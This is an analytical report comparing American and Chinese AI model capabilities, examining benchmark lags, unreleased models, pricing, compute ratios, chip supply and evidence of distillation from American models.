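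The gap in months and the gap in points can also move in opposite directions. In June 2024, Qwen2-72B was 14.8 months and 3.5 points behind. In January 2026, Kimi K2.5 was 5.7 months and 6.9 points behind, so the lag had more than halved while the gap in points had nearly doubled. Points are a better guide to how differently the two countries' models perform today, while months are a better guide to how quickly capabilities spread.

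On a test scored out of 100, the distortion is in the opposite direction, because percentage gaps shrink as scores approach the maximum. If one model has about 1.65 times another's odds of solving a task, the weaker model scores 20% below the stronger one when the weaker scores 50, but only 2% below when it scores 95.

### The published series

The organisations that have measured the gap more than once disagree about its direction. Several of them compare open and closed models, not countries.

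| Series | Earlier reading | Later reading | Direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI, open-weight lag | 3 months and about 7 points, October 2025 | 4 months and 8 points, January to May 2026 | Slightly wider |
| UK AISI, open-weight lag in hacking | 6 to 10 months, most of 2025 | 4 to 7 months, mid-2026 | Narrower |
| CAISI, American and Chinese trend lines | Closer together | About 460 Elo points and 8 months, spring 2026 | Wider in points |
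| Bloomberg Intelligence, benchmark percentage | 10% to 15%, then 9% in May 2026 | 6% in June, 3% in October | Narrower |
| Artificial Analysis, version 5 | 12 points, late October 2026 | 18 points, late November 2026 | Wider in points |
| Raschka, lag at release on a fixed index | 95 days, Kimi K3 in July 2026 | 64 days, Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026 | Narrower |

The one-month change in Epoch AI's estimate of the gap is too small to mean much. Epoch published the three-month figure in October 2025, using an earlier edition of its index, so the difference could easily come from rounding or revised scores.

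The fall in AISI's estimate is larger and probably reflects a real improvement in Chinese models' hacking skills. However, AISI's later range rests heavily on two models, and Epoch's October estimate for GLM-5.3 was six to seven months. The evidence doesn't show that the lag in hacking has kept shrinking since the summer.

Readers disagree about whether CAISI's chart shows the gap widening. A Hacker News thread from May, *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind*, emphasizes that the lines diverge. In *US vs China frontier model Elo over time*, tomwong001 concluded from what seems to be the same chart that the slopes are similar, with China six to nine months behind. In those notes, DeepSeek-R1 scores about 150 Elo points and DeepSeek V4 Pro about 800, a gain of 43 points a month over 15 months. American models gained about 54 a month between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The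 lines do seem to be diverging, but the American figure covers a shorter and unusually fast period.

Bloomberg Intelligence's 3% figure is based on LiveBench scores, which the Business Times gives as 81.1 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 83.4 for Anthropic's best model, a gap of 2.8%. DeepSeek's model ranked sixth, and only three of the top 15 were Chinese. The ceiling effect probably exaggerates the fall from 9% in May but can't explain all of it. If the best American model scored about 80 in May, its odds of earning any given mark were about 1.5 times those of the best Chinese model. By October the ratio was under 1.2. Chinese models therefore narrowed the gap on LiveBench, but it is one public benchmark, and Robert Lea, the Bloomberg analyst behind the 3%, warned that such rankings shift. Inc. Russia considered the 3% alongside CAISI's estimate of an eight-month lag and concluded that the gap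 had shrunk substantially but not disappeared.

Artificial Analysis gives a usable comparison only from late October. On version 4.3, in early September, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 53, while Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 still led the open-weight models. The next open model, a smaller GLM, scored 42, so the best Chinese models were at most 11 points behind. After the switch to version 5.0, the gap was 12 points. It grew to 18 over the following month, almost entirely on one version, so this is the only part of the series that shows a real widening.

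### Does the gap open and close in cycles?

Cloutier and colleagues argue against measuring the gap with a single trend line. They divide the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents) and use different benchmarks for each. Within each era, they set the best result on each benchmark to 100 and average the scores. An American company opens each era with a new kind of model and jumps ahead, then others work out how it was done and catch up.

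In the first era, Llama 2 70B scored 39.9 and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7, and no open model passed GPT-3.5 Turbo until Llama 3.1 405B did in July 2024. The reasoning era began with o1-preview in September 2024. DeepSeek-R1 started only 12.1 points behind, and its May 2025 update closed that gap 8.5 months after o1-preview's release. In the agentic era, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 4.8 months after Opus 4.5 was released. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that catching up takes half as long in each era as in the one before.

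Epoch's scores support the first half of this account. When OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024, the gap between the countries jumped from 4.7 points to 11.3. By January 2025, DeepSeek-R1 had cut it to 3.0. The gap widened again during the shift to agents, from 4.2 points in early November 2025 to 10.7 in late April 2026, before Kimi K3 cut it to 5.2.

The claim about halving is weaker. On Epoch's index, a Chinese model passed GPT-4 after 18 months, o1-preview after 4.3 months and Opus 4.5 after 4.4 months, so the time to catch up fell sharply once and then stopped falling. Cloutier and colleagues' own data show a lag of six months, not 4.8, if the agentic era starts with GPT-5.2, which did better than Opus 4.5 on their tests. They also compare open models with closed ones, and American open models did much of the early catching up.

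Passing the first model of an era is also easier than reaching the frontier, because the frontier keeps advancing. OpenAI and Anthropic released a new model every 51 days on average during the agentic era, compared with every 120 days in the reasoning era. When Kimi K2.6 passed Opus 4.5 on Cloutier and colleagues' tests, it was still 7.6 points behind the leading American model on Epoch's index.

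### 2023-24, 2025 and 2026

Averaging Epoch's data over every day of each year removes the effect of the release cycle. The table gives results under both counting rules.

| Period | Average lag, table's rule | Average lag, Epoch's one-point rule | Average gap in points | Lowest and highest lag, table's rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | 11.3 months | 7.2 months | 7.4 | 3.0 and 18.2 months |
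| 2025 | 4.9 months | 4.1 months | 5.4 | 1.1 and 8.5 months |
| 2026, to 1 September | 6.3 months | 6.0 months | 8.2 | 4.4 and 9.4 months |

#### 2023 and 2024

The gap in points narrowed quickly at first. In June 2023, the best Chinese model in Epoch's data was the small ChatGLM2-6B, 28 points below GPT-4. Yi-34B cut the gap to 9 points in November, and DeepSeek-V2 cut it to 3 in May 2024. But the lag in months kept growing until September 2024, because no Chinese model had quite matched GPT-4. American developers had barely improved on GPT-4 either, and Claude 3 Opus, released almost a year after it, scored only 0.3 points higher. By the end of 2024, American reasoning models were well ahead, and DeepSeek-V3 was almost 10 points behind.

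#### 2025

DeepSeek-R1 brought the lag down to its lowest point in January 2025, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day, according to 80,000 Hours. Chinese developers set four more records between July and December, but all four scored between 144.8 and 146.5, about the level of OpenAI's o3 from April. Over the same months, American companies released GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, and by the end of the year the lag was 8.5 months. The year had the smallest average lag of the three, but the gap was widening for most of the second half.

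Qian writes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that many people are still living in the "DeepSeek shock". The lag has never returned to its January 2025 level, which fits her description.

#### 2026

The lag peaked at 9.4 months in late January, just before Kimi K2.5. Chinese developers then set six records in less than six months, the largest a 3.8-point jump by Kimi K3. In a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI", Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote that Kimi K3 had overturned the "conventional wisdom" of a six-to-eight-month lag (quoted in Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, 2026).

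He was right that six to eight months was too long an estimate of the lag on the day Kimi K3 was released, when Epoch's scores put it 4.4 months behind. But those scores don't support the claim that China had caught up. By September the lag was back to about six months, and that month the Canadian news site BNN Bloomberg ran an Associated Press story with a headline about China closing the gap.

The average lag is still 1.4 months longer for 2026 than for 2025 under one rule and 1.9 months longer under the other, but these differences are no larger than the uncertainty about a single model. Kimi K3's lag at release would have been 7.1 months if its true score were at the bottom of Epoch's 90% interval, and 2.8 months if it were at the top. The rise in the average gap, from 5.4 points to 8.2, is clearer, and faster American progress accounts for part of it.

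In November, Tom's Hardware reported that Chinese models were falling further behind on the Artificial Analysis index. Half of the 18-point gap came from the index's switch to version 5.0, which widened the gap by 9 points in one day without any change to the models. Anthropic's new model accounts for most of the later increase, since the leading American score rose by 7 points in a month while Kimi K3.1 Pro gained one. This later increase is evidence that the capability gap grew that month, but a single release by one company is weak evidence of a trend, as Kimi K3 was in July.

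The gap looks more stable when measured as a time lag. On Raschka's fixed index, Kimi K3.1 Pro was closer to the frontier at release than Kimi K3 had been. 80,000 Hours' late-2026 figure of six and a half months is also close to Epoch's average for the first eight months of that year.

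## What comparisons of released models leave out

The lag of about six and a half months is based on models' release dates and the best scores they can reach. It leaves out unreleased models, the price of using each model, and the number of copies a country can run at once. Accounting for unreleased models and the number of copies makes the American lead larger, while accounting for price makes it smaller and removes it on some everyday work.

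### Unreleased models

The best-documented delay is Anthropic's. According to the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, staff began using an early version on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour safety review. Anthropic announced the model six weeks later, on 7 April, and gave it only to selected partners for defensive security work. The public got a similarly capable model, Claude Fable 5, on 9 June, three and a half months after staff began using the early version of Mythos Preview.

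To compare models by when they were first used internally instead of when they were released, an analyst has to know how long developers in both countries hold models before release. If American companies hold a model for *a* months and Chinese companies for *c* months, China's lag is the release-date lag plus *a* minus *c*. For example, if the release-date lag is seven months, and American companies hold models for three months and Chinese companies for one, the corrected lag is nine months. If companies in both countries hold models equally long, the lag doesn't change.

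ChinaTalk estimates the difference at about two months, on the grounds that Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models internal for months while Chinese developers tend to rush theirs out. It presents the figure as a personal estimate. The American half is easier to check:

| Model | First known inside the company | Release | Time held |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | About September 2022 | March 2023 | About 6 months |
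| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026 | 7 April 2026, to partners only | 1.4 months |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | By mid-July 2026, if scaling01's guess is right | Start of September 2026 | At least 1.5 months |

OpenAI reported spending six months on safety research, risk assessment and further development of GPT-4 before releasing it (*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, 2026). In 2025, another OpenAI model reached gold-medal standard on the International Mathematical Olympiad. Delaney and Acharya noted that August, in *The Hidden AI Frontier*, that OpenAI would not release it for months.

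The evidence on Chinese developers is much thinner. People familiar with Z.ai's plans told Reuters in November that the company had hoped to finish training GLM-5.5 and release it by the end of the year (The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026)). That would have left a few weeks at most between the end of training and release. But this was a plan described by anonymous sources, and the company was already behind schedule. Z.ai also delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks for safety reasons, which suggests that Chinese developers may be holding models back for longer as the models become more dangerous.

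Adding two months to Epoch's average lag of seven gives nine. For a single Chinese model the correction can be much smaller, because a rival may already have released a model as capable as the one a company was holding back. Epoch's scores put Kimi K3 4.4 months behind GPT-5.4 Pro, which OpenAI released on 5 March. Anthropic was using Mythos Preview internally nine days before that. If that early version was already above Kimi K3's level, counting from it raises the lag to only 4.7 months. Even if Moonshot released Kimi K3 the day it was ready, adding two full months would require an American model of that level by early January. GPT-5.4 Pro itself may have existed by then, but OpenAI has not said when it finished the model. Similarly, scaling01 kept the April date for Mythos Preview because nobody knows the internal dates of the other models.

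The gap in points can change more when unreleased models are counted. On 24 February, the best released American model on Epoch's index was Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 156.6, and the best Chinese model was Kimi K2.5, at 148.2, a gap of 8.4 points. Including Mythos Preview, at scaling01's estimate of 161, widens the gap to nearly 13. But the version that existed then may have been weaker than the one Anthropic announced, and the estimate could be about three points too high, so Mythos Preview could have added as little as one or two points to the gap.

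These comparisons leave out unreleased models, which have no release date to measure a lag from and usually too few public scores for an index. In September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind's AI Co-Mathematician as "Unreleased" and gives it no score. Epoch says unreleased models are one of two reasons its estimate of the gap between open and closed models may be too small.

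Longer holding times also distort the trend in the published lag. If American companies start waiting two more months before each release, a Chinese model will appear two months closer to the American frontier, even though nothing has changed inside the laboratories. scaling01 thinks Kimi K3 looked so close in July because OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back stronger models while the rules on releasing them were uncertain. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 less than seven weeks later, which is consistent with this explanation, but scaling01 only presumes that the model was finished in July.

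Comparisons of released models may leave out more in the future. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* reports interviews in which 20 participants clearly said what they expected companies to do with models capable of AI research. Half expected companies to keep them internal, and a fifth expected public release. One participant predicted that companies would train a large model, keep it, and sell smaller models distilled from it, partly to stop competitors distilling the original. Public tests would then compare smaller American models with full-size Chinese ones, if Chinese developers kept publishing theirs.

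Anthropic (2026) describes Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as two configurations of the same model. Mythos 5 is less restricted and goes to a few partners. Tests of Fable 5 should therefore be a fair guide to Mythos 5, except in areas such as hacking where the restrictions apply.

Publishing more dates would make the correction easier to calculate. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) proposes recording when a company announces a model, when it offers hosted access, when it publishes the weights, and when a given group of users can run it. Kimi K3 was announced and available through hosted access on 16 July, and its weights were published eleven days later. The date of first internal use would help most in measuring the lag, but only Anthropic has an obvious record of publishing one.

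### Price

Models ranked at their highest reasoning effort can change places when each gets the same budget.

Bloomberg Businessweek and the testing firm Vals AI gave seven models the same instructions for building a fictional online coffee shop, according to the Spanish version of the article in the Mexican newspaper El Financiero. Most of the sites worked fully, apart from occasional design errors. The bills were very different:

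| Model | Cost of the website | Websites for $49 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3.7 Max (Alibaba) | $4.08 | 12 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (OpenAI's budget model) | $4.35 | 11 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | $11.91 | 4 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | $48.99 | 1 |

In a test on a single task, Claude Fable 5 cost four times as much as Kimi K3 and twelve times as much as Qwen. But OpenAI's budget model cost about a third as much as Kimi K3, so the test doesn't show that American models are generally more expensive than Chinese ones. It used the strongest models from Anthropic and the leading Chinese companies, but cheaper ones from OpenAI and Google. The task was also easy for these models, so the results don't show how much better the more expensive ones would do on harder work, if at all.

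A made-up example shows how a budget changes the ranking on harder tasks. Suppose each attempt costs what the website cost, a program can check the result for almost nothing, and attempts are independent. On a moderate task, Fable 5 succeeds 80% of the time and Kimi K3 50%. On a hard task, the rates are 50% and 10%. A model with success rate *p* succeeds at least once in *n* attempts with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

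| Task and budget | Claude Fable 5 | Kimi K3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moderate task, one attempt each | 80% | 50% |
| Moderate task, $12 | Can't afford an attempt | 50% |
| Moderate task, $49 | 80% | 94% |
| Hard task, one attempt each | 50% | 10% |
| Hard task, $12 | Can't afford an attempt | 10% |
| Hard task, $49 | 50% | 34% |

Fable 5 does better on both tasks when each model gets one attempt. With a budget of $49, Kimi K3 does better on the moderate task because it can make four attempts, but Fable 5 still does better on the hard one. Real attempts are less independent than this comparison assumes, and repeating them doesn't help when a model lacks the necessary skill. That seems to have happened on ExploitBench, where Kimi K3 never took full control.

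#### Why list prices mislead

Companies charge by the token, at separate rates for new input, input the model has already read, and output. CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, a model of similar ability, using prices per million tokens of $1.74 for new input, $0.0145 for reread input and $3.48 for output for DeepSeek, and $0.75, $0.075 and $4.50 for OpenAI. Which model is cheaper therefore depends on the mix of tokens a job uses. The table applies those prices to four invented jobs.

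| Job | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Long agentic task: 400,000 new tokens read, 9.6 million reread, 100,000 written | $1.18 | $1.47 |
| Long document, short answer: 400,000 read, 5,000 written | $0.71 | $0.32 |
| Hard question: 2,000 read, 20,000 written | $0.073 | $0.092 |
| The same question, but DeepSeek writes 28,000 tokens | $0.101 | $0.092 |

DeepSeek is cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on the agentic task because rereading costs so little, but it costs more than twice as much on the long document. Its output tokens are 23% cheaper, but that saving disappears if it needs about 29% more of them to reach the same answer.

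CAISI avoided this problem by measuring the total cost of each task. DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher. CAISI excluded PortBench because CAISI's cost method can't yet handle partial scores, and ARC-AGI-2 because of the technical fault with GPT-5.4 mini.

CAISI's cost comparison used only one American model, GPT-5.4 mini, because it excluded those that did significantly worse than DeepSeek on public benchmarks or charged significantly more per token. A model with a higher token price can still cost less per task if it needs far fewer tokens, so CAISI may have excluded a better American competitor. It also counted only tasks that both models solved, so it left out money spent on failures. That hardly matters when the two models have similar ability, but it would make DeepSeek look cheaper than it is relative to GPT-5.5.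 For example, a model that costs $1 per attempt and succeeds 44% of the time costs $2.27 per success, while one that costs $1.50 and succeeds 78% of the time costs $1.92.

In CAISI's evaluation, DeepSeek V4 Pro was eight months behind the best American models. But it was level with or slightly ahead of GPT-5.4 mini, the one American model in its price range, which was only five weeks old.

#### Cheap Chinese models and strong ones

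Press coverage often pairs the ability of China's strongest model with the price of its cheapest. In Artificial Analysis' July figures, the average cost per task was $0.04 for DeepSeek's best model, $0.95 for Kimi K3 and $2.75 for Claude Fable 5, according to Hindustan Times' *America's AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals*. Kimi K3 cost about 24 times as much as DeepSeek's model and a little over a third as much as Fable 5.

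Prices also reflect how companies do business, not only how efficient their models are. Any cloud company can host an open-weight model, so competition pushes the price down. Hindustan Times reports that DeepSeek charged $0.28 per million tokens for V4 Flash, while the cheapest outside host charged $0.18. El Financiero cites Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence as saying that no Chinese AI laboratory has a clear path to profit and that they will lose money for years on their present strategy. A low price may therefore mean that investors are covering part of the cost.

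Companies on a budget save money by using cheaper Chinese models, whoever covers the difference in price. Ben Cera, the founder of the San Francisco start-up Polsia, told Businessweek that moving most of the company's work to MiniMax's M2.7 cut its AI spending from $1 million a month to $100,000. He uses Chinese models for background tasks and Anthropic's for real-time work, and would use only Anthropic's if cost didn't matter.

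There is good evidence that price narrows the gap on routine work, where several models succeed and the cheaper one has the advantage, but there is much less evidence on hard tasks. Government officials worried about the most dangerous thing a model can do should mostly ignore price, since a state or a well-funded criminal group can pay for the best model available to it.

### How many copies a country can run

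A benchmark tests one copy of a model at a time. A country that can run ten times as many copies can write more software, search more programs for flaws and run more experiments, even if the models are equally good. In Anthropic's ExploitBench results, GLM-5.3 built a complete attack in 12% of attempts and Mythos Preview in 14%. At those rates, 1,000 fresh targets of the same difficulty would yield about 120 attacks for GLM-5.3 and 140 for Mythos Preview, while running GLM-5.3 on 16,000 targets would yield almost 2,000.

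The number of tasks a country can finish in a day depends on how many chips it has, how fast they produce tokens, and how many tokens each task needs. scaling01 argues that published estimates understate the gap partly because they leave these factors out, and that in an all-out conflict it would matter whether a country had a million of Nvidia's recent Blackwell chips or only older, slower Hopper ones. The ChinaTalk podcast episode *Kimi and Xi* discusses why the ratio of computing power may matter more than the capability gap.

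Large models use up chips quickly. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* notes that Moonshot recommends running Kimi K3 on linked groups of at least 64 accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models. A million accelerators would make at most 15,625 such groups. A country with a sixteenth as many accelerators, roughly China's position by 80,000 Hours' figure for computing power, could run about 980. Each group can serve many users at once, but that doesn't change the sixteen-to-one ratio.

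American companies may also use larger models, which would reduce their advantage in the number of copies they can run. scaling01 mentions a rumour that Mythos has 10 trillion parameters, 3.6 times as many as Kimi K3. If the number of chips needed grew in proportion, a million accelerators would make up about 4,400 groups running the larger model, and the American advantage in copies would fall from 16 times to about 4.5. But American companies could also download Kimi K3 and run it with the full 16-fold advantage.

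Chinese chips can't replace Nvidia's one for one. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia's Rubin R200 has twice the memory of Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT, about five times the memory bandwidth (the speed at which it can fetch data) and 25 times the peak computing speed at low precision. At 4 bits per parameter, Kimi K3 takes up about 1.4 trillion bytes, which would fit on five Rubin chips or ten Ascends. Memory bandwidth usually limits how fast a model writes, so Rubin's practical advantage in serving a model is probably closer to fivefold than twofold. China's large electricity supply helps it run less efficient chips, but Qian argues that the country is limited by its shortage of advanced chips and memory.

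Popularity is a poor measure of how many copies of AI models China can run. Chinese models had over 60% of the usage on OpenRouter in July, according to El Financiero, but much of that usage can run on servers outside China. Polsia, for example, hosted MiniMax M2.7 in the United States. User numbers for each country's own apps are a slightly better measure, though a user who asks one question a day needs far less computing power than a company running agents all night. 80,000 Hours puts ByteDance's chatbot at about 380 million users a month and ChatGPT at more than twice that number every week.

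The direction of this correction is clear, because in every estimate American companies have several times more computing power than Chinese ones. Its size in months is unknown, because no published rule converts extra copies into months of progress. The conversion would also differ between tasks that split easily, such as checking thousands of programs, and tasks that a single model has to do from start to finish. Outsiders can't count the copies in use either, because companies don't publish how they divide their computing power between serving users and training the next model.

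## Why the gap is the size it is, and how to project it

Computing power also affects how good a country's models are, and that effect can be estimated as a lead measured in months. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimates that the American advantage in compute should produce a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation lets Chinese developers close about half of that lead. ChinaTalk calls this the best work on the question so far. The same short calculation can be used to estimate how the gap would change if one side gained or lost chips.

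### From a compute ratio to months

Better algorithms and data let a developer reach the same capability with less computation. Researchers therefore track "effective compute", which Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines as training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency. If a developer triples its training compute in a year, and its new algorithms need half as much compute for the same result, its effective compute grows sixfold.

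Suppose capability depends only on effective compute, and both countries' effective compute grows by a factor *g* every year. If American developers have *R* times as much as Chinese ones, the Chinese are where the Americans were *L* years ago, with *g*^*L* = *R*. So

L = ln R / ln g

With a ratio of 100 and tenfold annual growth, the lag is two years. The lag is proportional to the logarithm of the ratio, so each doubling of the ratio adds the same number of months.

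According to ChinaTalk, IFP puts the compute ratio between the top American and Chinese laboratories at about 16, including chips that the Chinese laboratories rent abroad. That ratio and IFP's lag of 13 months imply that effective compute grows by a factor of 16^(12/13), or about 13, each year. At that rate, each doubling of the ratio adds 3.2 months to the lag.

80,000 Hours describes distillation as equivalent to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. That fits, since it would cut the ratio from 16 to 4 and the lag from 13 months to 6.5. But it doesn't test the 13-fold growth figure, because cutting the ratio from 16 to 4 halves the lag at any growth rate.

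Growth of 13-fold a year could come from algorithms becoming three times as efficient and training runs using 4.3 times as much compute each year. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) says IFP used training compute and Epoch's capabilities index. ChinaTalk says the rate is based on how capabilities have risen with compute in the past.

A developer that is catching up may gain efficiency much faster than threefold a year, because it only has to reach a level that others have already reached. The LessWrong post *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* measures how quickly the cost of matching an old benchmark score falls, and in several score bands it fell 16- to 26-fold a year. A commenter thinks those rates overestimate algorithmic progress, but that threefold is too low. With the same growth in training compute, a ratio of 16 gives a lag of eight months if efficiency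 gains are 16-fold a year, and six months if they are 60-fold. Such gains could explain the measured lag without a separate allowance for distillation. However, cheap models often learn from expensive ones, so the faster rates probably already include some of the effect of distillation.

### How far to trust the 13 months

The result depends heavily on the ratio, and published ratios differ:

- War on the Rocks gives the United States about three-quarters of the world's high-end AI compute and China 15%, a ratio of 5.
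- Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).
- Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen team, put the American advantage at one to two orders of magnitude, or 10 to 100 times, in eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*.

The table gives the lag in months for these ratios, before any allowance for distillation.

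| Compute ratio | Effective compute grows 6-fold a year | 13-fold | 25-fold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 10.8 | 7.5 | 6.0 |
| 10 | 15.4 | 10.8 | 8.6 |
| 16 | 18.6 | 13.0 | 10.3 |
| 100 | 30.8 | 21.5 | 17.2 |

If the compute ratio is 5 and growth is 13-fold a year, compute alone gives a lag of 7.5 months. That is close to the lag Epoch measures, which leaves almost no catching up for distillation to explain. If the ratio is 100, something other than compute must account for more than a year of catching up.

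A ratio between laboratories is a better input than a national one, because companies train the models and national totals include chips used for other work. But accounts differ on what IFP's figure compares. ChinaTalk applies it to the top laboratories, 80,000 Hours to the two countries' total computing power, and Heffernan to training compute. All three give a single number with no margin of error.

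Spending gives a rough check. Heffernan cites a Goldman Sachs projection that five American technology groups will spend $764 billion on capital investment in 2026, 7.5 times the $102 billion projected for four Chinese groups. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* estimates that compute costs Chinese companies about 60% more than it would without sanctions. Together, these figures imply that American companies are adding about 12 times as much compute as Chinese ones, which is closer to IFP's 16 than to 5.

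The 6.5-month estimate for distillation is less certain. ChinaTalk says IFP calibrated it on scarce evidence, such as DeepSeek's experiments in which smaller models learned from R1's worked answers. Anson Ho's *Keeping up with the GPTs* shows that the benefit depends heavily on the test. Distillation reduced the pre-training compute needed several-fold on GPQA Diamond and by several orders of magnitude on MATH. A 1.5-billion-parameter student model scored 83.9% on MATH, against R1's 97.3%, but only 33.8% on GPQA, against R1's 71.5%.

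Across a wider set of tests, Ho tentatively concludes that the saving is "several-fold". In one of his examples, the open model Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. He treats that sixfold saving as an upper bound because distillation was only part of the method. In the formula, a twofold saving corresponds to 3.2 months and a sixfold saving to 8.4, so 6.5 months is plausible. DeepSeek was also copying its own model, whose full reasoning it could see, while a company copying Claude usually sees less of the model's reasoning.

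Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft told the Hindustan Times (*China increasingly depends on copying American AI*) that the gap could almost double without distillation. This seems to support IFP's estimate, but it is weak independent confirmation because Khan co-wrote an IFP report in August, *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026).

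In IFP's figures, distillation also accounts for all of the catching up. Subtracting its 6.5 months from 13 already gives the measured lag, so if copied methods and cheap training data shorten the lag by another two months, one of the other numbers must be wrong. ChinaTalk partly accepts this and suspects the total benefit of following the Americans is a bit more than 6.5 months.

The record since 2024 fits the estimate only loosely. US agencies say large-scale Chinese distillation had begun by late 2024, and the average lag on Epoch's index was shorter in 2025 than in 2024. But within 2025 the lag rose from 1.1 months to 8.5. For the formula to produce that rise, the ratio of effective compute would have to jump from 1.3 to 6 in eleven months. The formula can explain an average lag over several years but not the lag of a particular release.

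### Where China's chips come from

The United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China, according to 80,000 Hours, but has only about 16 times as much. China's use of American chips explains most of the difference, and those chips should supply about two-thirds of Chinese AI compute by the end of 2027. Without them, China would have a third as much compute, the US-to-China ratio would be 48, and the formula would give a lag of 18 months instead of 13. Access to American chips therefore shortens the lag by about five months, nearly as much as IFP attributes to distillation.

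Some of this supply is legal. In January the US approved sales of Nvidia's H200, a powerful AI chip, but Beijing told its companies not to buy it yet, to protect Chinese chipmakers. Chinese firms also bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards this year that fall just under the export limits. Others smuggle chips. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* estimated that $1 billion of banned chips entered China in a few months of 2025.

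Renting is the largest channel. Tencent has a deal to rent chips from the American company Oracle, and ByteDance runs a cluster in Norway, but most of the rented capacity is in Malaysia and Singapore. In 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, each with a suitcase holding 15 hard drives of training data, to train a model on about 300 rented servers. Enforcement can reduce physical shipments. After Washington threatened to restrict chip shipments to Malaysia and Malaysia began requiring export permits, Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%.

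China makes relatively few AI chips itself. In April, ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* estimated China's total stock of AI chips at the equivalent of 2.5 to 2.8 million Nvidia H100s, and this year's output of Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 910C, at 300,000 to 600,000. Each 910C is slightly worse for training than the H20, which Nvidia weakened for the Chinese market, and much of the production still uses parts that Taiwan's TSMC made before export controls tightened.

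### Can scarcity make developers more inventive?

Chinese developers might also get more out of each chip, but Ho argues this can't close a tenfold gap in compute. A new method helps a poorer developer catch up only if it helps that developer more than its richer rivals, and Ho expects the opposite. Testing new algorithms takes a lot of compute, and AI companies use most of the compute they buy for experiments. Some inventions, such as the transformer design behind today's language models, save more at larger scale. American companies also pay more. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. After adjusting for prices, the American salaries are still about twice as high.

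Copying an existing invention is easier than inventing something new. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-folding system, within seven months of its release. But US companies can also copy Chinese inventions, particularly since Chinese companies publish so much. Even a developer that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months for a training run, and the leaders would keep advancing during that time.

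The best case against Ho starts with DeepSeek's R1, which he discusses himself. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek used about 4 × 10^24 arithmetic operations to train it. Epoch guesses that OpenAI's o1 took ten times as many, on the speculative assumption that o1 was built on GPT-4o. R1 was about a month behind o1 on Epoch's index. If the guess is right, a developer using a tenth of the compute nearly matched the frontier. A follower can do this without inventing faster than the leader, because it only has to reach a known target with less compute. A small developer can also risk experiments that might fail, because a failed run uses a tenth as much compute. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* says Chinese laboratories lead the world in research on efficient models, and cites a DeepSeek method that reduces the memory a model needs while running.

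Ho would answer that American developers read DeepSeek's papers too, and a saving that both sides adopt leaves the ratio unchanged. The disagreement is about how long a saving stays with the developer that found it. If Chinese developers kept a permanent twofold advantage in efficiency, it would be worth 3.2 months. An advantage that rivals copied within a single training run would matter only around the release. R1 fits the second case, since the lag was back to about five months by May 2025. But nobody has separated DeepSeek's own engineering from what it copied, so R1 doesn't show how much of a tenfold saving a developer with little compute can find by itself.

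### The evidence on distillation

Anthropic has made the most detailed accusations. In February it reported that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to LawAI. In September it accused five Chinese firms of collecting more than 180 million messages in five months. It attributed 151 million of these to Alibaba and said they were aimed at software engineering and long tasks.

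OpenAI and Google have since made similar complaints, according to Toner's testimony to a Senate committee (2026). In September three US security agencies named six companies, the three from February plus Alibaba, Z.ai and StepFun (a Shanghai start-up). The agencies claimed that Z.ai had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by mid-2026 (Help Net Security, *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns*, 2026).

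This is good evidence that distillation happens at scale, but much weaker evidence of how much it helps. MiniMax accounted for about 13 million of the 16 million exchanges in February, but it has set none of the Chinese records on Epoch's index since 2023. Moonshot, with a far smaller share, set three between January and July 2026. Anthropic counted only the traffic it detected on its own service, so it may have missed a lot. Still, the amount of data a company takes from Claude seems to be a poor guide to how good its model is.

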